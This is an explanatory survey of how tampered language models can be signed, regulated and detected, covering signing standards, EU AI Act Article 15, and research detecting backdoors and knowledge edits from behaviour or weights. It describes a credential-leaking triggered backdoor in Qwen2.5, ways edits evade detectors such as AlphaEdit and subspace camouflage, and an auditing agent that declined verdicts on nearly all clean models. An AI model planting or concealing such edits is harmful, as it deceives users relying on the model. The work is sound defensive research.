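The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now publishes a common standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that covers all parts of a model and leaves the model's own files unchanged. Producers can use their own keys and certificates or a free service called Sigstore. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account, so producers have no long-lived key for an attacker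 to steal.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models carry a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signature with free software. One pictured example is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but doesn't by itself show that they match what Meta released.

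In a prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's site Kaggle automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity during the upload, checks the signature and displays the result. Sigstore records every signature in a public log, where a company could look for signatures that someone else had made in its name.

Signing is optional on Hugging Face, where Mithril published PoisonGPT. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that uploaders can sign each set of changes with a key registered to their account. The site marks changes as verified, unverified or unsigned. It also scans files for malware and suspicious code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

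Most users still have to verify model signatures themselves. In 2023, Google was working to make model-loading software verify signatures automatically. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS, still described this as a future possibility. The case for ordinary security practice is therefore stronger as advice than as a description of what people do. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to record any unsigned model as an open risk, which at least stops them from treating a missing signature as a pass.

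### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make protection against tampering a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out most chatbots, but it includes judging whether people are creditworthy, so it would probably cover a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans.

Under Article 15(5), these systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, the measures must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as model poisoning, the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". A malicious edit in a model that the bank downloaded and fine-tuned would fit this description well.

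The paragraph doesn't mention hashing or signing, so a company can choose its own measures. It also doesn't clearly cover an employee who edits a model, since an employee isn't a third party in the usual sense. *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the security of high-risk systems, describes its scope in almost the same words as the article.

The duty also leaves out people who only publish a model. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed law, explains that the requirement applies to the whole AI system and that a model alone is not a system. So someone who uploads edited weights would probably fall outside Article 15, while a bank that built a loan system on them would have to protect itself. Article 55 deals separately with general-purpose models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*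 (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the security rules of both articles.

### Valid signatures on bad models

Integrity checks compare a file with the version someone signed, so they can't detect a malicious edit made before signing. In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a trigger appeared, the model leaked a project's passwords or similar credentials. If ProjectDiscovery had signed this version, the signature would have been valid.

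An attacker may also be able to sign as someone else. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes this problem for ordinary software. Many sites sign whatever a logged-in account uploads, so an attacker who steals the account's access token can get a malicious release signed just like a real one. The same could happen on a model site that signs uploads automatically.

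Hugging Face reduced this risk in June 2026 by letting developers publish from an automated workflow without storing a permanent token (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). But Nesbitt points out that this kind of publishing makes the workflow itself the credential, so an attacker who takes over the workflow can publish a malicious release.

Insiders are harder to stop, because they may not need to steal anything. Maruseac says that interns have sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model. Training then continued from the damaged copy and produced a less accurate model. If the company signs the final model, the signature will be valid even though the model was sabotaged.

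CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, so that a change between the end of training and publication shows up as a mismatch. Signing again at publication adds evidence about who released the model. Kaggle's prototype signs only during the upload, so it can't detect earlier tampering. Even two signatures don't help if an insider tampers with the model before the first, or if the signer made the edit. A company could require a second employee to approve every change, as many do for software, but that employee would still have to know what the change does.

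### Models that should differ from the original

Many people download a model because someone has changed it. The imaginary news summariser from *Position* is supposed to summarise better than its parent, so its hashes won't match the parent's. Full fine-tuning may change nearly every weight, and compressing a model to save memory changes how the file stores them. A user therefore can't tell from a mismatch with the parent whether the publisher has added a malicious edit.

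If the edit comes as a separate adapter, such as a LoRA module, users can still download the original model from its developer and check it in the usual way. They then have to trust only the adapter, which could still contain harmful changes.

For other derivatives, the standard's developers want to record how one model came from another. CoSAI distinguishes a claim that a file is unchanged from a claim about how someone made it, such as "model X came from process P with inputs I". The producer signs the claim, and users decide whether they trust the producer. The second version of OMS, still in development in July 2026, is meant to put many such claims in one file, such as a claim that one model is a compressed version of another.

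Such a record makes it easier to find every model that descends from a bad one, but it doesn't prove that its claims are true. A publisher can sign a statement that a model was fine-tuned on news articles and leave out a later edit. If someone discovers the lie, users can stop trusting the publisher, but that doesn't prevent the attack.

### Proving how a model was made

Youssef and colleagues want hosting sites or other outsiders to verify that a modified model was produced only by the training its publisher claims. A model with an extra edit would fail this check even if it did everything its publisher promised.

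Some software distributors already do something similar. Debian, a version of Linux, builds programs from their source code on its own machines and signs the result, as Nesbitt explains, so users learn more from its signature than that the file is the one somebody uploaded. A model site could try to repeat the publisher's training, but it would need the data, the settings and enough computing power. Repeated training runs often differ slightly even with the same settings, so comparing hashes may not work. The site would have to decide how much difference to allow, and a small edit might fall within that limit.

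Neither the current OMS format nor the checks Hugging Face describes verify training in this way. The most advanced related tool is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and outside collaborators released in late 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Such a proof helps customers of hosted services, who can't hash the weights themselves. It could also show an outside tester that a company is serving the model it submitted for testing.

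FlashProve first commits to a fixed set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Customers download this commitment once, and each proof then refers to it. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is almost 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The main obstacle is that generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor capacity as generating them normally. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the running code matches the protocol that the team proved secure.

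If someone edits the weights after the company commits to them, the company can't produce valid proofs with the edited model. But if the edit was made before the commitment, every proof will be valid, because FlashProve proves only which weights produced an answer, not how those weights came about.

Youssef and colleagues also propose a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge". Publishers would state which editing methods they used and which facts they changed. In return, the hosting site would display a badge and recommend their models more prominently. The filter Hugging Face announced in May 2026 lets users search for fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models and compressed models, but it has no category for edited models.

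A badge like this would help honest developers explain their repairs, but an attacker could earn it by declaring several harmless edits and leaving out the harmful one. Some honest developers also can't fully disclose their edits. For example, publishing the details of an edit that removes a person's address from a model would reveal the address.

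## Can edited answers be detected from a model's behaviour?

Someone who downloads a model without a trustworthy signature can still look for edits by asking it questions. An edit pushes the model towards one answer, which may leave signs even when the text reads normally. Given a prompt and the model's answer, the detection task is to classify the answer as coming from pre-training (the first and longest round of training) or from a later edit.

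In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef and colleagues named this task DEED, short for "detecting knowledge edits", and trained the first classifiers for it. The investigator has the suspect model and a list of facts, each with a prompt p. The classifier f gives each fact a label:

$$f\bigl(h(p),\,q(p)\bigr)\in\{\text{edited},\ \text{unedited}\}$$

Here h(p) is a hidden state, the vector that the model's last layer produces at the last token of the prompt. The other input, q(p), is the list of the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. An investigator wouldn't know how the attacker had worded the edit, so the researchers tested the classifiers on paraphrases.

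### Unusually confident answers

ROME searches for a value that makes the model predict the new object, and the edited model often assigns that object a very high probability. On GPT-J, all four editing methods in the study raised the probabilities of edited facts, with ROME and MEND raising them most and MALMEN least. MEND also raised the probabilities of unedited facts, which makes them harder to distinguish from edited ones.

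The researchers made 1,000 edits with each method on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, once using facts from zsRE and once from CounterFact. They kept only the edits that also worked on a paraphrase, which left between 127 and 878 for each combination of method, model and dataset. They then trained a classifier on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, using AdaBoost, a standard method that combines many simple decision rules. The table shows its F1 scores on test sets in which half of the facts were edited. For the last row, they trained and tested the classifier on the original model, using the same facts.

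| F1 (%) | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| No edit | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

The last row is close to chance, so you can't tell from the questions alone which facts the researchers edited. The classifier must be detecting a change that the edits made to the model.

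A classifier that called every fact edited would find all the edits and be right half the time, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. On CounterFact, three of the four detection scores for MEND and MALMEN, which train a second network to make the edits, are below that, and the fourth is one point above it. The researchers suggest that these two methods are harder to detect because they mostly change the last few layers, while ROME and MEMIT change the middle ones.

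Using the probabilities without the hidden states raised the score for MEND on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact from 53.6% to 73.0%. The classifier found 91.5% of the edits (recall), but only 60.7% of its alarms were correct (precision). On a balanced test set, this means it also flagged about 59% of the unedited facts.

Hidden states help detect ROME and MEMIT edits. A classifier that used the hidden states of a single layer did no better than chance on the layers before the edit, but improved at the edited layers or shortly after them. On GPT-J and CounterFact, the second-to-last layer gave an F1 of 90% for ROME and 72% for MEMIT, compared with 85% and 67% for the last layer.

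If the classifier mainly detects confidence, it may also flag true facts that the model has seen thousands of times, such as the capital of France. Testing it on such facts would show how often this happens. The researchers ran a related test on GPT-J, which paired every edited fact with an unedited one that had the same answer. For example, an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin might be paired with the true fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. The F1 for MEMIT fell from 88.7% to 71.3% on zsRE and from 77.9% to 72.8% on CounterFact, so part of the original score probably came from recognising answers that were common among the edits.

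### Where the labelled edits come from

The victim of an attack has no labelled edits to train a classifier on. Youssef and colleagues propose that the investigator download the original model, make their own edits to it, train the classifier on the result and then apply it to the suspect model. This doesn't take many edits, since the scores improved little after about 50 training examples.

To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on edited versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and applied them to edited versions of two fine-tuned descendants, GPT-JT and a GPT-2 XL model trained to follow instructions. The classifiers still scored well, between 91.1% and 95.0% for ROME and between 71.4% and 79.4% for MEMIT. However, the researchers edited models that others had already fine-tuned. An attacker could edit first and fine-tune afterwards, which might weaken the signs of the edit.

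The investigator also has to guess what sort of facts the attacker changed. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on the other still scored between 82.7% and 90.8% for ROME edits, and between 70.4% and 76.8% for MEMIT edits. But a classifier trained on MALMEN edits from zsRE failed on CounterFact, with an F1 of 25.9% on the GPT-J descendant and 6.8% on the GPT-2 XL one. If these test sets were balanced like the others, the 6.8% score means the classifier found at most 7% of the edits.

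All of these tests assume that the investigator knows which editing method the attacker used. Mao and colleagues later trained a similar classifier on GPT-2 XL. It also detected ROME and MEMIT edits accurately, but they report that such classifiers don't generalise well to editing methods missing from the training data. An attacker who expects such a check can choose a less common method.

Toketive needs no labelled edits. It asks the model the same question in different encodings, and has an F1 of 84.2%. But a changed answer doesn't prove that someone edited the fact, because a model can change its answer for other reasons. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained prompts that bring back a model's answers from before an edit, and the same technique raised the share of correct answers in unedited models by 53.9%.

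### Telling harmful edits from honest updates

A DEED classifier would flag an update of the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz as readily as a planted falsehood, since both are edits. It is more useful for a user to know whether the edit was harmful. Xiaopeng Li and colleagues trained classifiers to determine this in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*.

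Their dataset has 1,432 questions. They used 1,157 of these for edits and left 275 unedited.

| Type of edit | Questions |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 307 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 307 |
| Honest factual update | 221 |
| Bias | 178 |
| Offensive statement | 144 |

Most of the harmful answers came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful texts, and GPT-4o wrote questions to match them. The honest updates came from zsRE. The researchers edited four models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with three methods that don't depend on a named subject. FT-M trains one MLP layer, GRACE stores the new answers in an added module, and UnKE rewrites one layer.

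They then trained eight classifiers to sort each question into one of the five types or "unedited". Five used the model's hidden states. The other three used BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to process the question and the answer, and two of these also used the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The average F1 was 74.5%. The best classifier, which combined BERT with the probabilities, scored 86.1% on Llama 3.1 after edits with FT-M. BERT with only the text scored between 72.1% and 82.1%, so most of this performance doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. This is partly reasonable, because an insult can be recognised from the text, but a user who reads the answer can recognise it without a classifier.

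More worryingly, the classifiers worked almost as well when the edits had failed. UnKE edits only raised the share of questions to which Llama 2 gave the planted answer from 1.2% to 2.1%, yet a simple classifier based on hidden states still had an F1 of 81.9%. GRACE's edits took effect on only 3 to 4% of rephrased questions, but the classifiers' average score across all methods was slightly higher on rephrased questions than on the original ones.

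Xiaopeng Li and colleagues conclude that even a failed edit leaves traces that can reveal what the attacker intended. This is possible where the edit changed the weights, but a simpler explanation is that the classifiers learned to recognise the questions. A zsRE question about someone's profession is very different from one written to invite an insult, so a classifier can tell them apart even if nobody has edited the model.

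The results on unedited models support the simpler explanation. Every answer from such a model should be labelled "unedited". The published scores appear to be averages over the possible labels. If they are, the classifiers labelled more than 70% of the answers as edited in 20 of the 24 tests, and a user who checked an unedited model with one of them would usually conclude that someone had tampered with it.

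The researchers are more optimistic than Mao and colleagues about detecting edits made with unfamiliar methods. They trained their two best classifiers on edits from one method and tested them on another, and most of the scores stayed above 60% of their normal level. That is a low threshold, since 60% of an F1 of 84% is about 50%. The results also varied widely. On Llama 3.1, the BERT classifier scored 76.4% when trained on GRACE and tested on FT-M, but 7.5% when trained on FT-M and tested on GRACE.

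### In-context edits behind an API

Many people use a model through an API, which lets their software send questions to a company's servers. They can't see the model's weights or the full input it receives. Someone who controls part of the service could add an in-context edit to each question, and the user would see only the altered answer.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to detect such edits from the ten highest probabilities for the next token, which some companies provide along with the answer. They took 2,000 false facts from CounterFact and asked about each one twice, once with the added text that IKE uses to change the answer and once without it. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, on half of the resulting 4,000 examples and tested it on the other half.

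| In-context edits (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 |

The DEED classifiers detect edits to a model's weights almost as well from ten probabilities as from 1,000. Cutting the number to ten lowered the F1 by less than five points in every case but one.

However, all the unedited examples were questions with nothing added. IKE makes the input much longer, so the classifier may have learned to detect a long input that contains the answer, whether or not that answer is false. Real services routinely add instructions, earlier messages and search results to questions. A search result that names the new chancellor overrides what the model learned in training, just as an in-context edit does. A fairer test would compare malicious additions with these ordinary ones.

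The method also depends on which probabilities the service reports. In 2025, Xiaopeng Li and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as offering the top 20, Grok the top eight, and Claude none. If the operator adds the text, it could also report false probabilities.

### The cost of false alarms

Like Toketive, these classifiers can find an edit only if the investigator asks about the edited fact, and checking many facts produces many false alarms. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the investigator would also have to guess the trigger.

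Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 facts, of which an attacker has edited ten. The classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 5% of the unedited facts. These rates are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where π is the share of facts that are edited, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. With π = 0.0001, R = 0.95 and F = 0.05, this comes to about 0.19%. The classifier flags nine or ten of the edited facts, along with about 5,000 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is real.

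The measured rates are mostly worse than this. The false-positive rate on a balanced test set can be calculated from the published precision and recall. For the best result in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, the rate is about 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms. For MEMIT on GPT-J with CounterFact, the rate is about 20%, and the classifier would find seven or eight of the ten edits while wrongly flagging some 20,000 facts.

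For half of the flagged facts to be actual edits, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000. An investigator could get closer to that rate by flagging only the most suspicious facts, but would miss more edits. Nobody knows how many more, because the largest test set for an edited model contained only 815 unedited facts, too few to measure such a low rate.

Checking a shorter list of answers helps if the list includes the edited ones. If a hospital checked 1,000 drug doses and ten of them were edited, the illustrative classifier would flag about 59, and roughly one in six of those would be edited. A pharmacist could look up 59 doses in an afternoon. With the longer list, the classifier would flag 5,000 answers, but that is still only a twentieth of the total, so using it may be worthwhile if comparing each answer with a reliable reference takes a lot of work. But if the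 hospital already has the correct doses in a database, it can compare all 1,000 answers with the database, which would also catch accidental errors.

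## Can an edit be found in the weights alone?

Behavioural tests work only if the investigator asks about the right fact. Someone who has the weights can look for the edit itself without knowing which fact was changed. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Youssef and colleagues tried this, mainly with ROME edits, assuming that the investigator has only the edited model.

### One strong direction in a matrix

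ROME's change has rank one, so it can only move the matrix's outputs along a single direction. Whether the change stands out depends on its size relative to the original matrix. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 1. If an edit adds 10 to the second diagonal entry, the singular values become 11 and 3, and the larger one comes almost entirely from the edit. If the edit adds only 1, they become 3 and 2, so the larger one is unchanged and the edit accounts for half of the smaller one.

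Real models show both patterns. Youssef and colleagues split edited matrices into their SVD parts and measured the cosine similarity between each part's direction and the edit's, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part had a similarity of 0.98, so it is essentially the edit. In GPT-J it scored 0.77, and the second-largest part also resembled the edit (0.45). In Llama 3 it scored only 0.20, and the next three parts scored between 0.25 and 0.37, varying widely from edit to edit. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern as GPT-J, with lower values.

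The mark is therefore clearest in GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and much fainter in Llama 3, from 2024. Four models are too few to tell whether age, size or design explains the difference, but it would be unwise to expect a mark as clear as GPT-2 XL's in a current model.

An investigator can't calculate these similarities without knowing the edit. Every matrix has a largest part, whether or not it has been edited, so the investigator needs some other sign that an edit produced that part.

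### Telling an edited matrix from an unedited one

One possible sign of an edit is how much the model's text changes when the largest parts of a matrix are removed. Youssef and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 the beginnings of 100 Wikipedia passages and had each model write five more tokens. They repeated this after removing the largest part of the matrix, then the two largest, and so on up to 15. For each passage, they counted how many different continuations the 16 versions produced. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 and 1.84.

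The passages had nothing to do with the edited facts, so this test doesn't require a list of facts that might have been edited. But the paper compares averages and gives no error rates. To judge a single model, an investigator would have to decide what count is suspicious, without the original matrix's count for comparison. Other layers of the same model might be a rough guide, if their counts turn out to be similar.

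Another test looks at the rows of the matrix. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in ROME's change point the same way, so adding the change makes the rows of the matrix more alike. The researchers measured this with the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different rows:

$$\mathrm{pcs}(W) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Here w₁ to wₙ are the rows of W. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96.

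In GPT-2 XL, the original matrix had a score of 0.00009, and the average score after an edit was about 60 to 200 times as high, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, it was roughly 8 to 27 times as high. The edited matrices also stood out clearly from the unedited matrices in all the other layers. An investigator could therefore calculate the score for every layer and look for one far higher than the rest, without needing the original weights or any training examples.

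The simplest test doesn't work on Llama 3, where about half of the rows in ROME's change point one way and half the other, so the pairs that become more alike cancel out those that become less alike. The score stayed close to zero after every kind of edit. The test works only on the two oldest of the four models, and the researchers don't report it for Qwen2.5.

### Detectors for backdoored models

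Two later studies tried to judge whole models or add-on modules from their weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents, used 114 models that the researchers had edited and 103 unedited public ones. They tested a classifier that uses measurements of the weights to estimate the probability that a model was edited. They also gave each model to an AI agent that could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

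Both approaches could identify edited models. However, OpenAI's Astra, which found more of the edits than the other agent, declined to give a verdict on nearly every clean model, so a company checking a download would rarely be told that it is safe. All the edited models were variants of three base models, while most of the clean ones were different models. A classifier could score well partly by recognising those three base models, so a more useful test would use edits to a model it has never seen.

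An agent that is only allowed to read the weights does worse. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), agents received a base model and two adapters as plain text and had to pick the malicious adapter without running any code. Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases, a result that guessing would produce about once in 100 tries. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 14, no better than chance. No agent found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. When the researchers tested a poisoned model, Astra mostly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. These changes came from training, which may spread small changes over all the weights, so detecting them is a different task from detecting a ROME edit.

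*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that an edit's small size doesn't prove it is undetectable, since other signs may remain in the weights or the behaviour. In GPT-2 XL, ROME alters only one matrix out of hundreds, and the row test easily detects the change.

### Reading the planted answer with EditScope

A user who knows that someone edited a matrix still doesn't know which answers to distrust. Youssef and colleagues therefore built EditScope, which tries to recover the planted answer from the edited matrix. If an attacker had changed Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, EditScope should produce the word "baseball" without anyone asking about Jordan or sport.

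1. Add five new tokens to the model and give them random vectors. These tokens mean nothing and stay the same throughout.
2. Take an edited matrix whose planted object is known, put it into the model in place of the original and run the model on the five tokens.
3. Adjust the weights of one layer so that the planted object becomes more probable as the output. The edited matrix itself stays fixed.
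4. Repeat this with the other training matrices until the results on a separate set of 100 stop improving.
5. Put in the suspect matrix and read the model's output.

The spillover formula for ROME may explain why a meaningless input can bring out an edit to Michael Jordan. Any key that isn't at right angles to the edited one (after the adjustment by C) picks up some of the residual, which leads the model to the planted object. The trained layer only has to turn the five tokens into a vector that picks up enough of the residual. Youssef and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to ROME making the planted object far too probable.

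The researchers trained EditScope on 600 edited matrices from 20 relations, such as "plays sport" or "mother tongue". They tested it on 300 more edits from those relations and 330 from 11 unseen relations. The table gives the share of planted objects that EditScope named correctly when the researchers trained the other weights in the edited layer. r-ROME is an improved version of ROME.

| Planted object named (%) | ROME, known relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, known relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
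|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

EditScope works nearly as well on Llama 3 as on the GPT models, although the SVD and row tests found little on Llama 3. Evidently, a trained model can still read an edit that is spread over several SVD components. Training a layer before the edit worked about as well, but accuracy fell the further the trained layer was after the edit.

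The scores on unseen relations probably overstate the method's performance slightly, because a new relation can share answers with relations seen in training. In the paper's examples, "Sweden" is the planted answer both for the country where a university is located and for the country where a film was made. A stricter test would use only answers that never occur in the training edits.

EditScope also returns an answer for any matrix, edited or not. It was tested only on matrices that contained a successful edit, so its scores don't measure how it handles unedited ones. An investigator would first have to establish that the matrix was edited, and the tests for that are weaker than EditScope.

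An edited fact has a subject, a relation and an object, so finding the planted object recovers only one of the three. To recover the relation, Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a logistic regression on them. With five possible relations, it identified the right one for 90% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 79% in Llama 3. With 30, accuracy fell to 65% and 27%, compared with about 4% for guessing. EditScope can't identify the subject, so the investigator might learn only that the edit makes some athlete a baseball player.

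This still helps with the false alarms that make a long list of facts so laborious to check. Suppose the model answers "baseball" for 1,000 of the facts on the list, and one of these is the edit. A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag about 51 of them. About one alarm in 50 would be real, compared with one in 530 when the same classifier checked 100,000 facts.

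### Where the training edits come from

EditScope needs hundreds of edited matrices with known objects. In the experiments, the researchers made these by editing the original model, and the test matrices came from the same model. But the scenario assumes that the investigator doesn't have the original matrix. If they did, they could subtract it from the suspect matrix and would hardly need EditScope.

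An investigator could make the training edits on top of the suspect matrix instead. Every training example would then contain both the attacker's edit and a new one, and the correct output would always be the new object. EditScope might therefore learn to ignore the attacker's edit, which it is supposed to find. The paper doesn't test this.

A more promising case is a model that someone has both fine-tuned and edited. The investigator can often download its parent, but the difference between the two models' weights combines the fine-tuning with the edit. They could train EditScope on edits to the parent and apply it to the suspect matrix. The classifiers that use a model's behaviour still worked after a similar transfer to fine-tuned descendants, at least for ROME. It is unknown whether EditScope would, because its trained layer and the suspect matrix would come from two models that no longer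 quite match.

The relation classifier has the same problem because it also learns from edited copies of the original. Only the row test and the count of continuations, among the paper's methods for finding or reading an edit, need no training edits.

### Edits made with other methods

The investigator also has to guess the attacker's editing method. Youssef and colleagues repeated the EditScope experiment with three methods that each change five or six matrices. This time they trained the layer just before the edited ones.

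| Planted object named (%) | Known relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The MEND result is useful to defenders because MEND was among the hardest methods to detect from a model's answers. MEMIT's edits were harder to read on Mistral, though the researchers think better training settings might help.

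EditScope fails completely on edits made with AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to protect the model's other knowledge. AlphaEdit projects each change so that it has almost no effect on a large sample of keys already in the store. The researchers attribute the failure to the planted object being less dominant than after a ROME or MEMIT edit. Less spillover may also mean that a meaningless input reveals little of the edit.

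This is a serious gap. The code for AlphaEdit is public, and even an attacker who isn't thinking about detection has good reason to choose it, because it does less damage to the rest of the model.

### Recovering the subject from two versions

An AlphaEdit edit is much harder to hide from someone who also has the original weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun and colleagues work from the difference between the original and edited weights, which contains only the edit. Their method recovers the edited fact's subject, which EditScope can't identify.

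The algebra is short. MEMIT's change is Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K holds the edited keys, R their residuals, and C again stands for the stored keys. A standard identity for inverse matrices turns this into

$$\Delta = R\,(I + K^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}$$

and multiplying by C from the right removes the last factor:

$$\Delta C = R\,(I + K^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\mathsf T}$$

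The rightmost matrix is now Kᵀ, so every row of ΔC is a combination of the edited keys. The investigator doesn't need to know R.

The small ROME example with C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] shows the effect. The edit changed W from the identity to [[1, 0], [1, 0]], so the difference is [[0, 0], [1, −1]]. Its only nonzero row, (1, −1), does not match the key the edit used, k\* = (1, 0), but multiplying the difference by C gives [[0, 0], [1, 0]], whose nonzero row is k\*.

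A key is only a list of numbers, so the investigator still has to find the name that belongs to it. They run the original model on a stock sentence such as "The mother tongue of … is" with each candidate name in turn, and record the key k. This works because a subject's key changes little with the surrounding sentence. An SVD of ΔC gives N directions that span the edited keys, where N is the number of edits. With these directions as the columns of V, the score of a candidate is

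$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V^{\mathsf T}k\rVert_2}{\lVert k\rVert_2}$$

This is the share of the key's length that lies in the edited directions. In the example, the candidate (1, 0) scores 1, (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 and (0, 1) scores 0. The N candidates with the highest scores are the suspects.

For single ROME edits on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the method always ranked the right subject first among 2,000 candidates. For batches of 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, it found between 93% and 100% of the subjects. The method needs C, but for MEMIT an estimate from 100 text samples was enough. When the list contained ten million names instead of 2,000, the share of subjects found fell by at most three percentage points. The list must include the right subject, but using such a long list makes this requirement easier to meet, at least when the edit is about a person with a known name.

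Comparing the outputs of the two models is much less effective. Sun and colleagues ranked the same candidates by how much the next-token probabilities had changed. On Llama 3, after 100 edits to CounterFact facts, this found 68% of the subjects edited with MEMIT and 45% of those edited with AlphaEdit, while using the weights found 99% for both methods.

To find out what the edit changed about a subject, the method fills 1,000 sentence templates with the name and runs both models on them. An edit usually makes the model almost certain of its answer. The method therefore measures the entropy H of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain and near zero when it is certain, and ranks the templates by

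$$\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A fall from 3 to 0.1 scores 29, while a fall from 3 to 2 scores only 0.5.

This step is less reliable. After 100 MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, the right template came first in about half the cases and was among the top 20 in at least 94%. On zsRE, which uses questions, it came first in 8 to 33% of cases. Some failures come from side effects of the edit. For instance, after an edit changed where the band Anaal Nathrakh was formed, the model also became very confident about the location of the band's "headquarters", and the right template ranked 17th.

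This method is useful for finding out what an attacker wanted, or for checking an update that a company describes as a correction. A defender who only wants to remove an edit, and can restore the original weights, doesn't need it. If the company declares three corrected facts and the weight difference has rank four, the declaration is incomplete. Saving the weights at lower precision can raise the rank, because rounding changes many entries slightly, so the auditor would have to count the large singular values instead.

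### Concealment and auditing

Sun and colleagues are mainly concerned with privacy. If a company edits a person's phone number out of an open model, anyone who kept the old version can find the person's name and then ask that version for the number. For 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the full procedure included the original answer in its top 20 results in 74 to 81% of cases.

They therefore propose a countermeasure called subspace camouflage. It replaces the weight change with another that has the same effect on the edited subjects, but whose difference from the original points towards a blend of those subjects and unrelated real subjects, which serve as decoys. The strength of the blend can be adjusted.

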